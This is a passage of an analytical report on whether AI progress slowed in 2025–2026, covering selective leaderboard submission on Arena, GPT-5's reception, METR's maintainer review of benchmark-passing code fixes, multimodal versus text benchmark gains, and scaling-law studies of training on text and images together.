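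### Selective submission

A company can also raise its rating by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, more than the rise from GPT-4 to o1. The researchers also submitted their own private versions to the real site, where even a few were enough for a large gain.

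A company that picks the highest of several scores benefits from luck and also learns which style of answer voters like. Singh and colleagues found that Arena used proprietary models in more comparisons than open ones and removed fewer proprietary models. The proprietary developers therefore got more data on voters' preferences, which they could use to train models specifically for Arena.

As with leaked test questions, a constant advantage wouldn't change the trend. If companies selected more aggressively in early 2025 and less after the study came out that April, the ratings would exaggerate both the fast rise and any later slowdown. The study can't show whether that happened. Arena ratings are therefore better evidence that people prefer today's models to GPT-4 than of how the pace of improvement has changed from quarter to quarter.

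### The reception of GPT-5

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *New Scientist* called its gains modest and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, not with GPT-4. He wrote that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" if it came out today. GPT-4 could handle 33,000 tokens at a time and cost $37.50 per million tokens, compared with 400,000 tokens and $3.44 for GPT-5.

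Lovely's reply answers the claim that little had changed since 2023, but not the complaint that GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3.

OpenAI also handled the launch badly. It withdrew its older models without warning, the new system had technical faults, and users couldn't tell which model was answering them. Many missed GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Arena's voters seem to share that preference. In November 2026, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting ranked 113th, below GPT-4.5 (96th) and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o (101st), although it is far better than either at graduate-level science.

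Few users had seen the improvements from reasoning models before GPT-5. Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Most people therefore moved to GPT-5 from GPT-4o, not from o3. But GPT-5 answered many of their questions without long reasoning, so they often still didn't see what reasoning models did best.

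Marcus raises a different objection, that businesses don't report finding newer models much more useful. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after GPT-5's release, but he has a commercial interest in them, and higher demand doesn't show that the models became more useful. Businesses may also need years to benefit from better models. Obegi points out that factory owners first attached electric motors to layouts designed for steam, and took about 40 years to redesign their factories around electricity. Businesses could therefore see weak returns whether the models are improving quickly or slowly.

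Users' impressions can be wrong too. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR tested professional judgment more directly in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes go into a software project. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34%, for instance, got an adjusted score of 50%.

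Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't solve the problem. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when automated tests did.

The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones. That difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance. It falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best at their release, and it reverses for one of the three projects. METR calls this weak evidence of slower improvement.

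*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the maintainers' approval rates show a possible jump in late 2024 and no improvement since early 2025. A step fits the data slightly better than a gentle slope, with a squared error of 0.0117 against 0.0129. But METR tested only five models, four of which came out within about seven months in 2025, so a difference this small can't rule out steady improvement.

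Approval rates also don't capture some of the progress. The share of approved fixes barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many fixes that would have failed the tests now had poor style as their only fault. A maintainer would reject either kind, though poor style takes much less work to repair.

The study may underestimate the models in other ways. The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the fix after a review. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the automated tests, after finding an exception in only 1 of 27 problems it checked. But OpenAI's audits found that some of these tests reject working fixes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study can't show whether progress slowed in 2026.

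### Research work inside OpenAI

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads OpenAI's chart of research tasks as roughly flat in 2026, while benchmark scores were still rising quickly. His later comparison with METR's trend, which ran to October, showed slow growth instead.

The chart covers one company over a short period, and the researchers choose which tasks to give the models. If they delegate harder work as the models improve, the success rate can stay level. For example, a researcher who once delegated only routine four-hour jobs might now delegate difficult ones of the same length. Naam expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and he argues mainly against a runaway acceleration.

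### Professional tasks and writing

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, gives a more favourable picture. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that they rated the model's work at least as good as the expert's in about 12% of comparisons for GPT-4o, about 40% for GPT-5 and 71% for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

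The gain on GDPval from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is about 1.5 in log-odds, not far below the 1.77 on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.2 added another 1.3 in four months. These results suggest that recent progress extends beyond work a machine can grade. However, OpenAI designed the test and sells the models, some tasks call for slides or spreadsheets instead of plain text, and each comes with complete instructions, which real work often lacks. METR suspects that its warning about code also applies to an adapted version of GDPval, so a good score may overstate how useful the work would be in practice.

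Other professional tests compare models with each other, not over time. Stanford HAI reports that models score 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, and that the top 15 are sometimes only three points apart.

The length of text that leading models could handle with 80% accuracy grew about 250-fold in nine months on two tests, one about following a story and the other about finding several passages in a long text. Understanding long documents remains harder. On LongBench v2, a difficult test of this skill, the best model scored 57.7%, while human experts with a 15-minute limit scored 53.7%.

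There is less evidence on writing quality. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's creative-writing category by four points, although it was only eighth in text chat overall. A single ranking doesn't measure how quickly writing has improved, and Arena's visitors may not prefer the stories an editor would publish. In a better test, editors would compare stories that GPT-4 and a 2026 model wrote from the same instructions, without knowing which model wrote which.

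Progress has probably been slower on text work that is hard to check than on mathematics and code, but the evidence is weak. The maintainers' study and Naam's chart suggest slower progress, while GDPval, which compares successive models on the same professional tasks, shows large gains. There is even less evidence that models are improving at this work more slowly than they were in 2023. Arena's top rating rose faster in 2025 than in the two years before, and its flat stretch in 2026 lasted only about six months.

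## Progress on images, audio and video compared with text

One possible explanation for any slowdown on text tasks that are hard to check is that developers shifted their effort to images, audio and video. In 2023 the best models handled text much better than images. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, while its image-reading version, GPT-4V, scored only 56.8% on a similar exam with pictures. Developers looking for large gains had good reason to work on these other media, where models still made many mistakes and customers could easily see an improvement. A company has a limited number of researchers and chips, so those it used for this work were not available for text. On this view, the same shift in effort explains both the flattening of scores on older text exams and the excitement about video.

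This view combines three claims:

- Models improved faster on images, audio and video than on text.
- Developers moved effort from text to those areas.
- Text ability stalled as a result.

Benchmark scores can test the claim about speed. They can also show whether text stalled, though not why.

### College exams with pictures

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), the best-known visual exam, resembles MMLU. It has about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, nearly all with a picture, such as a chart, painting, medical scan or page of sheet music. For comparison, 90 final-year students answered questions in their own subjects, with textbooks but no internet. They scored between 76.2% and 88.6%, and people usually quote these as the scores of human experts.

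On MMMU, GPT-4V scored 56.8% in late 2023 and GPT-4o scored 69.1% in May 2024. For later models, the most consistent series is Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), which uses a revised version of the exam with four options per question. GPT-4o scored 64.0% on this version, o1 77.4%, GPT-5 81.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.2%. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6%, slightly above the best students. Stanford HAI labels several of these figures as MMMU scores. Because the revised questions are harder, this makes the rise since 2023 look a little smaller than it was.

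Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on this exam, for the same reason it stopped testing them on GPQA Diamond. Sixteen models scored between 87.4% and 90.6%, and a single score has a standard deviation of about one point. The best score rose by only 2.4 points in the seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the flat end of the MMLU curve meant that progress on text had stalled, these results would mean the same for images.

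Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists newer models, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both at 89%. It may use a harder format than Vals AI, so these scores don't show that models have got worse since September.

### The same models on text exams

MMLU-Pro is the closest text equivalent, since it also covers many college subjects. GPQA Diamond covers only three sciences, but it left models more room to improve over this period. In the table, the MMLU-Pro scores after GPT-4o's come from Stanford HAI. The GPQA Diamond scores come from Epoch AI, except GPT-5.6 Sol's, which OpenAI measured itself.

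| Model | MMMU-Pro, four options (images) | MMLU-Pro (text) | GPQA Diamond (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 64.0% | 72.6% | 49% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 77.4% | 89.3% | 76–77% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 81.5% | 87.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 88.2% | 91.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 88.8% | – | 94.6% |

The next table turns these scores into gains, using the three scales introduced earlier for text exams.

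| Period and exam | Points gained | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 24 | 67% | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 19 | 68% | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, MMMU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA Diamond | 46 | 89% | 2.90 |

Models gained about 30% more points on the visual exam than on MMLU-Pro, but their visual scores started lower, so they had more points to gain. Error rates fell by about two thirds on both exams, and the gains in log-odds were nearly equal. On GPQA Diamond, another text exam, models gained almost twice as much in log-odds as on the visual exam.

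Guesses are correct less often on MMLU-Pro because it has more options per question than the other two exams. After subtracting the expected number of lucky guesses, the visual gain is 1.6 against 1.4 for MMLU-Pro, and 1.7 against 3.3 for GPQA Diamond. The correction barely changes the comparison.

The strongest evidence for the "shifted" view comes from the period after o1, but it depends on using MMLU-Pro to measure progress on text. From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, models gained 0.78 in log-odds on the visual exam and only about 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, they gained 1.7 after o1, about twice as much as on the visual exam. MMLU-Pro seems to have stopped registering improvement at high scores, since GPT-5 scored two points lower on it than o1 but did much better on graduate-level science.

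Computer-use agents have improved by nearly the same amount on a visual test as on a text test. On OSWorld, where an agent uses ordinary programs by looking at the screen, Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%. On Terminal-Bench, the text counterpart, the score rose from 20% to 77.3%, as reported earlier. These gains are 2.7 and 2.6 in log-odds. The visual gain took longer, though. OSWorld's best score was 12% at its release in April 2024, while the rise on Terminal-Bench began in 2025.

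OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol on image and text tasks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a particular button or menu in a screenshot of professional software, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%, cutting errors by 68%. On transcribing printed string quartets, it rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. On text tests, Astra cut errors by 86% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but only by about a quarter on GPQA Diamond. The tables show very large gains on both image and text tasks in a single release, but OpenAI chose which tests to list, so they can't show which kind of ability improved more overall.

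### Answering without the picture

Some questions in MMMU, a visual exam, can be answered without the images. Without image input, GPT-4 scored 34.9% overall and 53% in the humanities and social sciences, while random guessing scored 22.1% overall.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of image questions that can be answered without the image. One shows a cartoon about the Grange, a 19th-century American farmers' movement, and asks which group supported it most. A text-only model picked "Western farmers" based on the history alone. Another asks for the labels on a drawing of a virus infecting a bacterium, and only one of the options lists the stages in their normal order.

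MMMU-Pro removes questions from the MMMU benchmark that models can answer without seeing the image. Four text-only models attempted each question ten times, and MMMU-Pro excludes every question that at least three of them answered correctly in most attempts. It also raises the number of options from four to as many as ten, and adds a second version in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photograph, so the model has to read it from the image.

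GPT-4o's score fell at each stage:

- original MMMU: 69.1%
- filtered questions, four options: 64.7%
- filtered questions, up to ten options: 54.0%
- question inside the image: 49.7%

The drop of nearly 11 points from adding options overstates how much GPT-4o had been guessing. If it knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten, so fewer lucky guesses explain roughly half of the drop. The other half probably came from wrong options that were more tempting than the original ones.

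These shortcuts inflate the trend only if newer models use them more than older ones did, which they may. The filter removed questions that text-only models of 2024 could guess, but 2026 models are better at history and biology and can probably guess some of the remaining ones. The Vals AI series also uses the version of MMMU-Pro least protected against these shortcuts, with only four answer options. Testing the newest models without the pictures would show how much of their 90% score depends on the pictures.

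### How much of the gain is better reasoning

Even on questions that require an image, perception may be less of an obstacle than knowledge and reasoning combined. For the original MMMU benchmark, annotators examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. In one perception error, the model misjudged a left-to-right, top-to-bottom order. In one knowledge error, it identified a double circle in a diagram but not the symbol's meaning in computer science.

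By that count, a model that perceived images as well as GPT-4V but made no mistakes of knowledge or reasoning would have scored about 81% on MMMU. That is an upper estimate, because fixing the reasoning on a question may only expose a perception error. Still, GPT-5 scored 81.5% on the filtered version, so a large part of the gain up to GPT-5 could have come from abilities unrelated to images.

MMMU-Pro repeated the analysis on 60 of GPT-4o's mistakes in the screenshot version and found that reasoning errors accounted for 46%. The samples are small and the models and formats differ, so the rise from 26% in the earlier analysis is only suggestive. GPT-4o transcribed the text in the screenshots with about 92% accuracy, and telling it to transcribe the question first made almost no difference to its score, so reading the words was not the main obstacle.

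When Yue and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write out its reasoning before answering, its score on the ten-option version rose from 42.7% to 55.0%. The model and the pictures were the same, so the 12-point gain came from reasoning in text. For GPT-4o, the same instruction added 14.5 points in technology and engineering but only 1.6 in art and design.

When Vals AI tested several later models with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning added two points for Claude Opus 4.5, four for Claude Opus 4.1 and nine for Grok 4 Fast. The 13-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 on this exam therefore probably came largely from extended reasoning, which also raised text scores in late 2024. Comparing progress on images with progress on text as if this gain belonged only to images counts the same improvement twice.

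### Counting, clocks and small details

Some tests depend much more on seeing. *ZeroBench*, from early 2025, has 100 handmade questions that its designers selected because the leading models failed them. In one, the model has to calculate the total price of ordering every item once from a menu photographed at an awkward angle. In another, it has to count dumbbells and kettlebells and add up their weights.

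In the launch results on the ZeroBench website, none of the 20 models answered any question correctly on the first attempt. With five attempts per question, the best model answered 7% correctly at least once. A year later, the best score on this measure was 19%, and the best model answered 6% correctly in all five attempts. Most of the remaining failures involved counting objects and recognising details.

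Humanity's Last Exam, which is mostly text, is a fair comparison because its organisers also selected questions that the models of the time failed. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on it rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. That is a gain of at least 1.7 in log-odds, compared with 1.1 for the five-attempt score on ZeroBench. Models seem to have improved faster on very hard text questions than on very hard visual ones.

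However, ZeroBench may understate progress because each question takes several steps. The designers split the questions into an average of 3.4 smaller ones, and the best model at launch answered 24% of those correctly. A model that got each step right 60% of the time would answer only about 18% of the full questions correctly, so a large improvement in visual ability can produce a small rise in the score.

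Clock reading is the best-known example of weak vision in AI models. ClockBench has 180 clock designs with four questions each. The first question is whether the clock shows a valid time and, if so, what time it is. The others involve adding time, turning a hand or changing time zone. Stanford HAI reports that people read the valid clocks correctly 90.1% of the time, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.4, the top model in March 2026 (Stanford HAI gives both 50.1% and 50.6%). When models were wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

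| Model | ClockBench | MMMU-Pro, four options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.9% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.6% | 87.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well as a good student on college questions with pictures but read fewer than one clock in ten correctly. Within about three months, the clock score rose from 15% for GPT-5.2 to about 50% for GPT-5.4, while the score on the college questions hardly changed. The clock scores are not very exact. The Decoder reported 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the test came out, and a later version of the leaderboard lists the same model at 18.9%, but that difference is much too small to explain GPT-5.4's gain.

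Long reasoning has greatly improved models' scores on exams with pictures, but it doesn't seem to help them read clocks. On ClockBench, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL trained for long reasoning scored 14.4%, while the ordinary version scored 39.4%. Stanford HAI also describes an experiment by Saxena and colleagues that separates seeing from reasoning. Their questions about dates on a calendar mostly require reasoning once the model has read the page, and o1 answered 80% of them correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. On 62 pictures of clocks, o1 got three right and GPT-4o got five.

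Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that models had seen too few clocks showing different times. According to Stanford HAI, extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images helped with familiar styles but not with real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the hour and minute hands also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. The difficulty therefore seems to lie partly in combining several visual clues, and more clock pictures alone may not fix it.

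Specialised charts also remain hard for recent models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71% on a test of charts that professionals use, such as survival curves and contour maps. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, designed the test and reported the scores. Without scores for older models, the results don't show how fast chart reading has improved.

### Video and speech

There is little evidence about how fast leading models have improved at understanding video. *Video-MMMU* (2025) tests whether a model can learn from educational videos in 30 subjects. According to Stanford HAI, the benchmark uses 300 videos that average about eight minutes. For each video, one question tests whether the model can identify a detail, a second whether it understands the idea, and a third whether it can apply the idea to a new case.

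People scored 74.4% overall, compared with 65.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 61.2% for GPT-4o. On a separate measure of how much watching the video improved the answers, people scored 33.1 and GPT-4o 15.6. About a third of the models did worse after watching. The AI Index bases its finding that models learn poorly from video on these results, but its chart includes no main model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic released after 2024, so it can't show how well current models do or whether progress was faster on video than on text.

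OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its gpt-realtime speech model scored 82.8% on Big Bench Audio, a set of reasoning problems read aloud, up from 65.6% for its December 2024 model. That halved the error rate in eight months, which is fast. But the problems come from an older text benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect better reasoning rather than better processing of audio, as with exams that include pictures.

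Measurements of generated video cover short periods too. VBench-2.0 scores videos on qualities such as whether bodies look right and objects obey physics. Google's Veo 3 leads Stanford HAI's chart of these scores with 66.7%, ahead of OpenAI's original Sora at 58.4%. In a Google DeepMind study of more than 18,000 videos, Veo 3 also beat Veo 2 on all seven measured tasks. Video generation has improved, but it has no natural text equivalent for comparison. Veo is also a separate system from Google's Gemini language models, so its progress doesn't show whether the language models got better or worse.

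Stanford HAI presents Arena's "vision" ranking as a comparison of image generators, but the ranking lists chat models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it appears to measure how well they answer questions about pictures. It also covers a single moment, so it doesn't show progress over time.

### Whether text lost out

The scores don't show that models have generally improved faster on other media than on text. On exams with pictures, models improved about as much as on MMLU-Pro and much less than on GPQA Diamond. In 2026, models improved very quickly at reading clocks and finding things on a screen, but they also did so at research-level mathematics. The measurements for video and speech are too few or too old to support a conclusion.

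Benchmark scores don't show whether developers shifted their effort from text to other media. GPT-5.4's large improvement in clock reading might have come from a major investment in vision or from one engineer adding the right training images. A company might also spend heavily on video understanding for a year and make little progress. Better evidence would be the share of staff, computing power and training data that each company devoted to each medium each year, but the large developers don't publish those figures.

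The claim that progress on text stalled has the least support. The models that improved on the multimodal benchmark MMMU-Pro between 2024 and 2026 also eliminated most of their remaining errors on graduate-level science. GPT-6 Astra made its largest visual gains in the same release that nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier. If developers did divert effort from text, they didn't divert enough to stop progress on it.

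Performance on text tasks might still have improved even faster if the same models had not also been trained on images. Scores from released models can't rule that out, because outsiders have no text-only versions to compare them with. Testing this possibility requires training otherwise similar models with and without images.

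## Experiments on training with text and images together

Researchers have compared otherwise similar models trained with and without images, but only with models that are much smaller than the leading ones and cheap enough to train dozens of times.

Training on images could reduce a model's text ability in two ways. The images could interfere, if learning about them takes up parameters the model would otherwise have used for language. They could also displace text, if a developer with a fixed budget trains on a trillion tokens of images instead of a trillion more tokens of text. An experiment that adds images to a fixed amount of text measures only interference, while one that divides a fixed total between text and images measures both effects together.

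### Adding images late or early

In the older and cheaper method, often called late fusion, developers start with a finished text model. They attach an image encoder, a separate network that converts each picture into a series of vectors the language model can process much like tokens. They then continue training on captioned pictures and questions about pictures. In early fusion, the model trains on a mixture of text and images from the start.

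With late fusion, developers can protect text ability completely by freezing the language model and training only the added parts. Meta did this in 2024 with Llama 3.2 90B, which is essentially Llama 3.1 70B with extra parts for images. Epoch AI gives the two models almost identical scores on its combined index, the ECI (125.7 and 125.5). But a frozen language model also can't learn anything from the images.

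### The mixed-modal scaling law

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended the Chinchilla law to models that learn two kinds of data at once. They ran more than 250 experiments with text, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech, code and chemical formulas. The models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters. For seven pairs of data types, they trained models on equal amounts of each type and fitted this formula:

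joint loss = (L₁ + L₂) ÷ 2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each with N parameters and trained on only one type of data. D is the total number of tokens from both types. C is the synergy term, the most that learning the two types together can reduce the loss. The last two terms represent competition, and they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. A, B, C, α and β differ for each pair of data types.

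Suppose C is 0.10 and the competition terms add up to 0.16 for a small model. Its loss is then 0.06 higher than the average loss of the two separate models. If the competition terms fall to 0.07 in a larger model, joint training lowers the loss by 0.03. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two effects cancel the competition barrier.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that a model with about 28 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens, would reach the barrier with the least compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. The prediction is impressive because the formula came from models with at most 6.7 billion parameters. They didn't run a similar test for images and text.

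A model can cross the barrier without getting better at text, because the law predicts the average loss on both types of data. Suppose separate models have losses of 2.50 on text and 3.50 on speech, while a joint model has 2.55 and 3.35. The average loss falls from 3.00 to 2.95 even though the loss on text rises. This seriously limits the law's use for judging whether images have held text back.

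### How later work revised it

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, studied models trained from the start on text, captioned images and web pages with pictures. Loss fell by about 20% for each hundredfold increase in training compute, almost the same rate as for GPT-3, a text-only model. This suggests that mixed training doesn't run into diminishing returns sooner. But the loss is an average over the types of data, so it doesn't show progress on text alone, and one model's loss can fall at the same rate as another's while remaining higher.

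Shukor and colleagues also compared early and late fusion, but they used "late" for models with a separate image encoder, even when training mixed text and images from the first step. Early fusion did better in small models, and the difference disappeared in larger ones. That result is about how to build the network, so it doesn't show when developers should introduce images during training.

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several of these studies added text-only data to captioned images, which changed both the mixture and the amount of data, so either change could explain an improvement. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, address another weakness of the 2023 law by estimating transfer separately in each direction, which allows for text helping images more than images help text. Their formula also covers unequal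 mixtures and repeated data.

The 2023 law implies that competition fades as models grow. However, in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found one penalty that hardly changed with size, which was the harm to text ability when captions are introduced late in training. Their largest model had 3.5 billion parameters, far below the 28 billion of the speech prediction, so the penalty could still fade in larger models, but nothing in their results suggests that it will.

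### What late training on images does to text

Liew and colleagues gave every model the same text and captioned images, changing only the order. The table shows their results for models with one billion parameters. In HellaSwag, a model chooses a sensible ending to a passage from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Text-only tokens before the first images | Share of captioned images afterwards | Text loss | HellaSwag |
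|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 3.03 | 48.6% |
| 4 billion | 48% | 3.04 | 48.0% |
| 17 billion | 63% | 3.08 | 47.0% |
| 25 billion | 78% | 3.16 | 45.7% |
| 34 billion (all the text) | 100% | 5.85 | 31.4% |

The last model was trained first on text and then only on captioned images, which destroyed most of its language ability. Keeping 22% text in the later stage prevented nearly all of that loss, though the model still scored about three points lower on HellaSwag than one trained on mixed data from the start.

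The table has no text-only model, but the formula that Liew and colleagues fitted can estimate what one would have scored. For their smaller models, with 300 million parameters, it gives these text losses:

- the same text, without images: 3.38
- the same text, with captioned images mixed in from the start: 3.41
- the same total number of tokens, all of them text: 3.33

Interference therefore raises the loss by about 0.03, and using the rest of the budget on images instead of more text raises it by about another 0.04. The formula's estimate for the mixed model matches the measured loss almost exactly, but the two text-only figures are calculations that nobody has checked by training the models.

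Larger late-fusion models from 2024 show how much the training data matters. LLaVA-OneVision 72B and NVIDIA's NVLM-D 72B both started from the text model Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Wenliang Dai and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that, on average across four text tests, LLaVA-OneVision scored 6.3 points lower than Qwen2-72B-Instruct and NVLM-D scored 4.3 points higher.

Images probably contributed little to NVIDIA's result, the best-known evidence that image training can improve text ability. Dai and colleagues had also added high-quality text-only data and many mathematics and reasoning problems that included pictures. NVLM-D's score on the mathematics test MATH rose from 59.7% to 73.1%, which accounts for more than three quarters of the total gain, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Additional mathematics training explains that pattern better than a general benefit from images. Separating the two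 effects would require training Qwen2 on the same new text without the pictures.

Moonshot AI's early 2026 report on Kimi K2.5 has a similar difficulty. The company trained its text-only Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. In smaller trials, it found that a low share of images throughout training worked better than a high share near the end, which agrees with Liew and colleagues' findings. It also reported that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised text scores from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA Diamond.

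The gain on GPQA Diamond is only about four questions. MMLU-Pro has thousands of questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't easily explain the gain there. But visual problems also require reasoning in words, and the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text problems might have helped as much or more.

### Mixing text and images from the start

Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran a cleaner test in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026). They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Each model used about 1.5 billion parameters to process a token.

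The researchers measured text ability by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On held-out text similar to the training text, the model that also learned from silent, uncaptioned video had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model. Extra text can't explain that gain, but longer training might, because the model with video trained for twice as long.

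Adding captioned images made text perplexity worse, even though captions are extra text. Tong and colleagues suggest that the captions caused this because they differ so much from ordinary web pages. The captions that differed most from the main text also worsened perplexity the most. They tested only three sources of captions, but the comparison with video suggests that images themselves don't harm text ability. On a second set of text, less like the training data, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

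Tong and colleagues then trained models with a range of compute budgets. At the largest budget, 10²¹ operations, these were the perplexities:

| Type of network | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (a fixed set of parameters processes each text token) | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Mixture of experts (the model picks a few of many small sub-networks for each token) | 12.0 | 12.3 |

Images helped slightly in one kind of network and hurt by the same amount in the other. Converted to loss, each difference is between 0.02 and 0.025. By the Chinchilla formula, a gain of that size at this scale is equivalent to very roughly 30% more training compute, which is small but useful. Khandelwal and colleagues found that repeating a run with different random starting values changed the loss by less than 0.3%. If that also holds here, both differences are too large to be chance.

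The mixture-of-experts result is more relevant to current models, many of which use that design. Mixture of experts improved both models but improved the text-only model more, so a benefit found in one design can't be assumed in another.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, examined more closely how the network's design affects competition between text and images. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Perplexity was 0.27 worse than a text-only model's when text and images shared both parts, but 0.21 better when images had their own feed-forward part. The same data could help or hurt text depending on the design, so the size at which competition turns into benefit can't be a fixed property of text and images.

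The images in that test were plain coloured rectangles, though. They can't have taught the model anything useful about the world, so the gain must have come from some side effect of the training. With real photographs the gain disappeared, and perplexity was 0.08 worse than with text alone. Han and colleagues interpret this as competition for limited parameters. But perplexities in their small models were mostly in the high teens, so the difference is less than half a percent and could easily be noise from a single run.

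They also started with 50 billion tokens of text and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images. Scores on 11 text tests dropped only slightly, even with four times as many image tokens as text tokens. Training the model to generate images instead had no clear effect on its text performance.

In another experiment by Han and colleagues, models scored higher on text when images were introduced later in training, but those models had also read more text. Each model trained on a trillion tokens in total, split evenly between text and images once the images were introduced. A model that saw images from the start therefore got 500 billion tokens of text, while one that first saw them after 800 billion tokens of text got 900 billion. Liew and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict these, kept the amount of text constant and found that introducing images early was better.

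Displacing text with images can hurt text performance much more than interference does. Han and colleagues' model averaged 41.9% on the text tests when text made up only 10% of a trillion-token run, and 44.5% when text made up 20%. A developer that replaced most of its text with images would therefore get a model that was worse at text tasks, whereas one that added images to all the text it already had would probably see very little decline.

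### Text-only and multimodal open models

Released models are larger than any of these experimental ones, but comparisons between released models are less controlled. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the text-only model V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base, 25 days later. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI score of 133.1 and R1 a score of 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. Since September 2024, the field's best models have taken almost six months on average to gain that much.

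DeepSeek worked on R1 for longer than the 25 days between the releases, so the 6.6-point gain over that period doesn't measure the pace of research. It does show that post-training could still improve a text model a great deal without any images. A gain of that size would be hard to explain if language models had already learned all they could from text by late 2024.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, several Chinese companies released open models, some of which accept images and some of which don't.

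| Model | Release | Accepts images | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | no | 146.5 | 144.8–147.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | yes | 148.2 | 146.7–149.4 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | no | 146.2 | 144.5–147.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | February 2026 | no | 146.8 | 140.2–147.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | February 2026 | yes | 147.2 | 145.1–148.2 |

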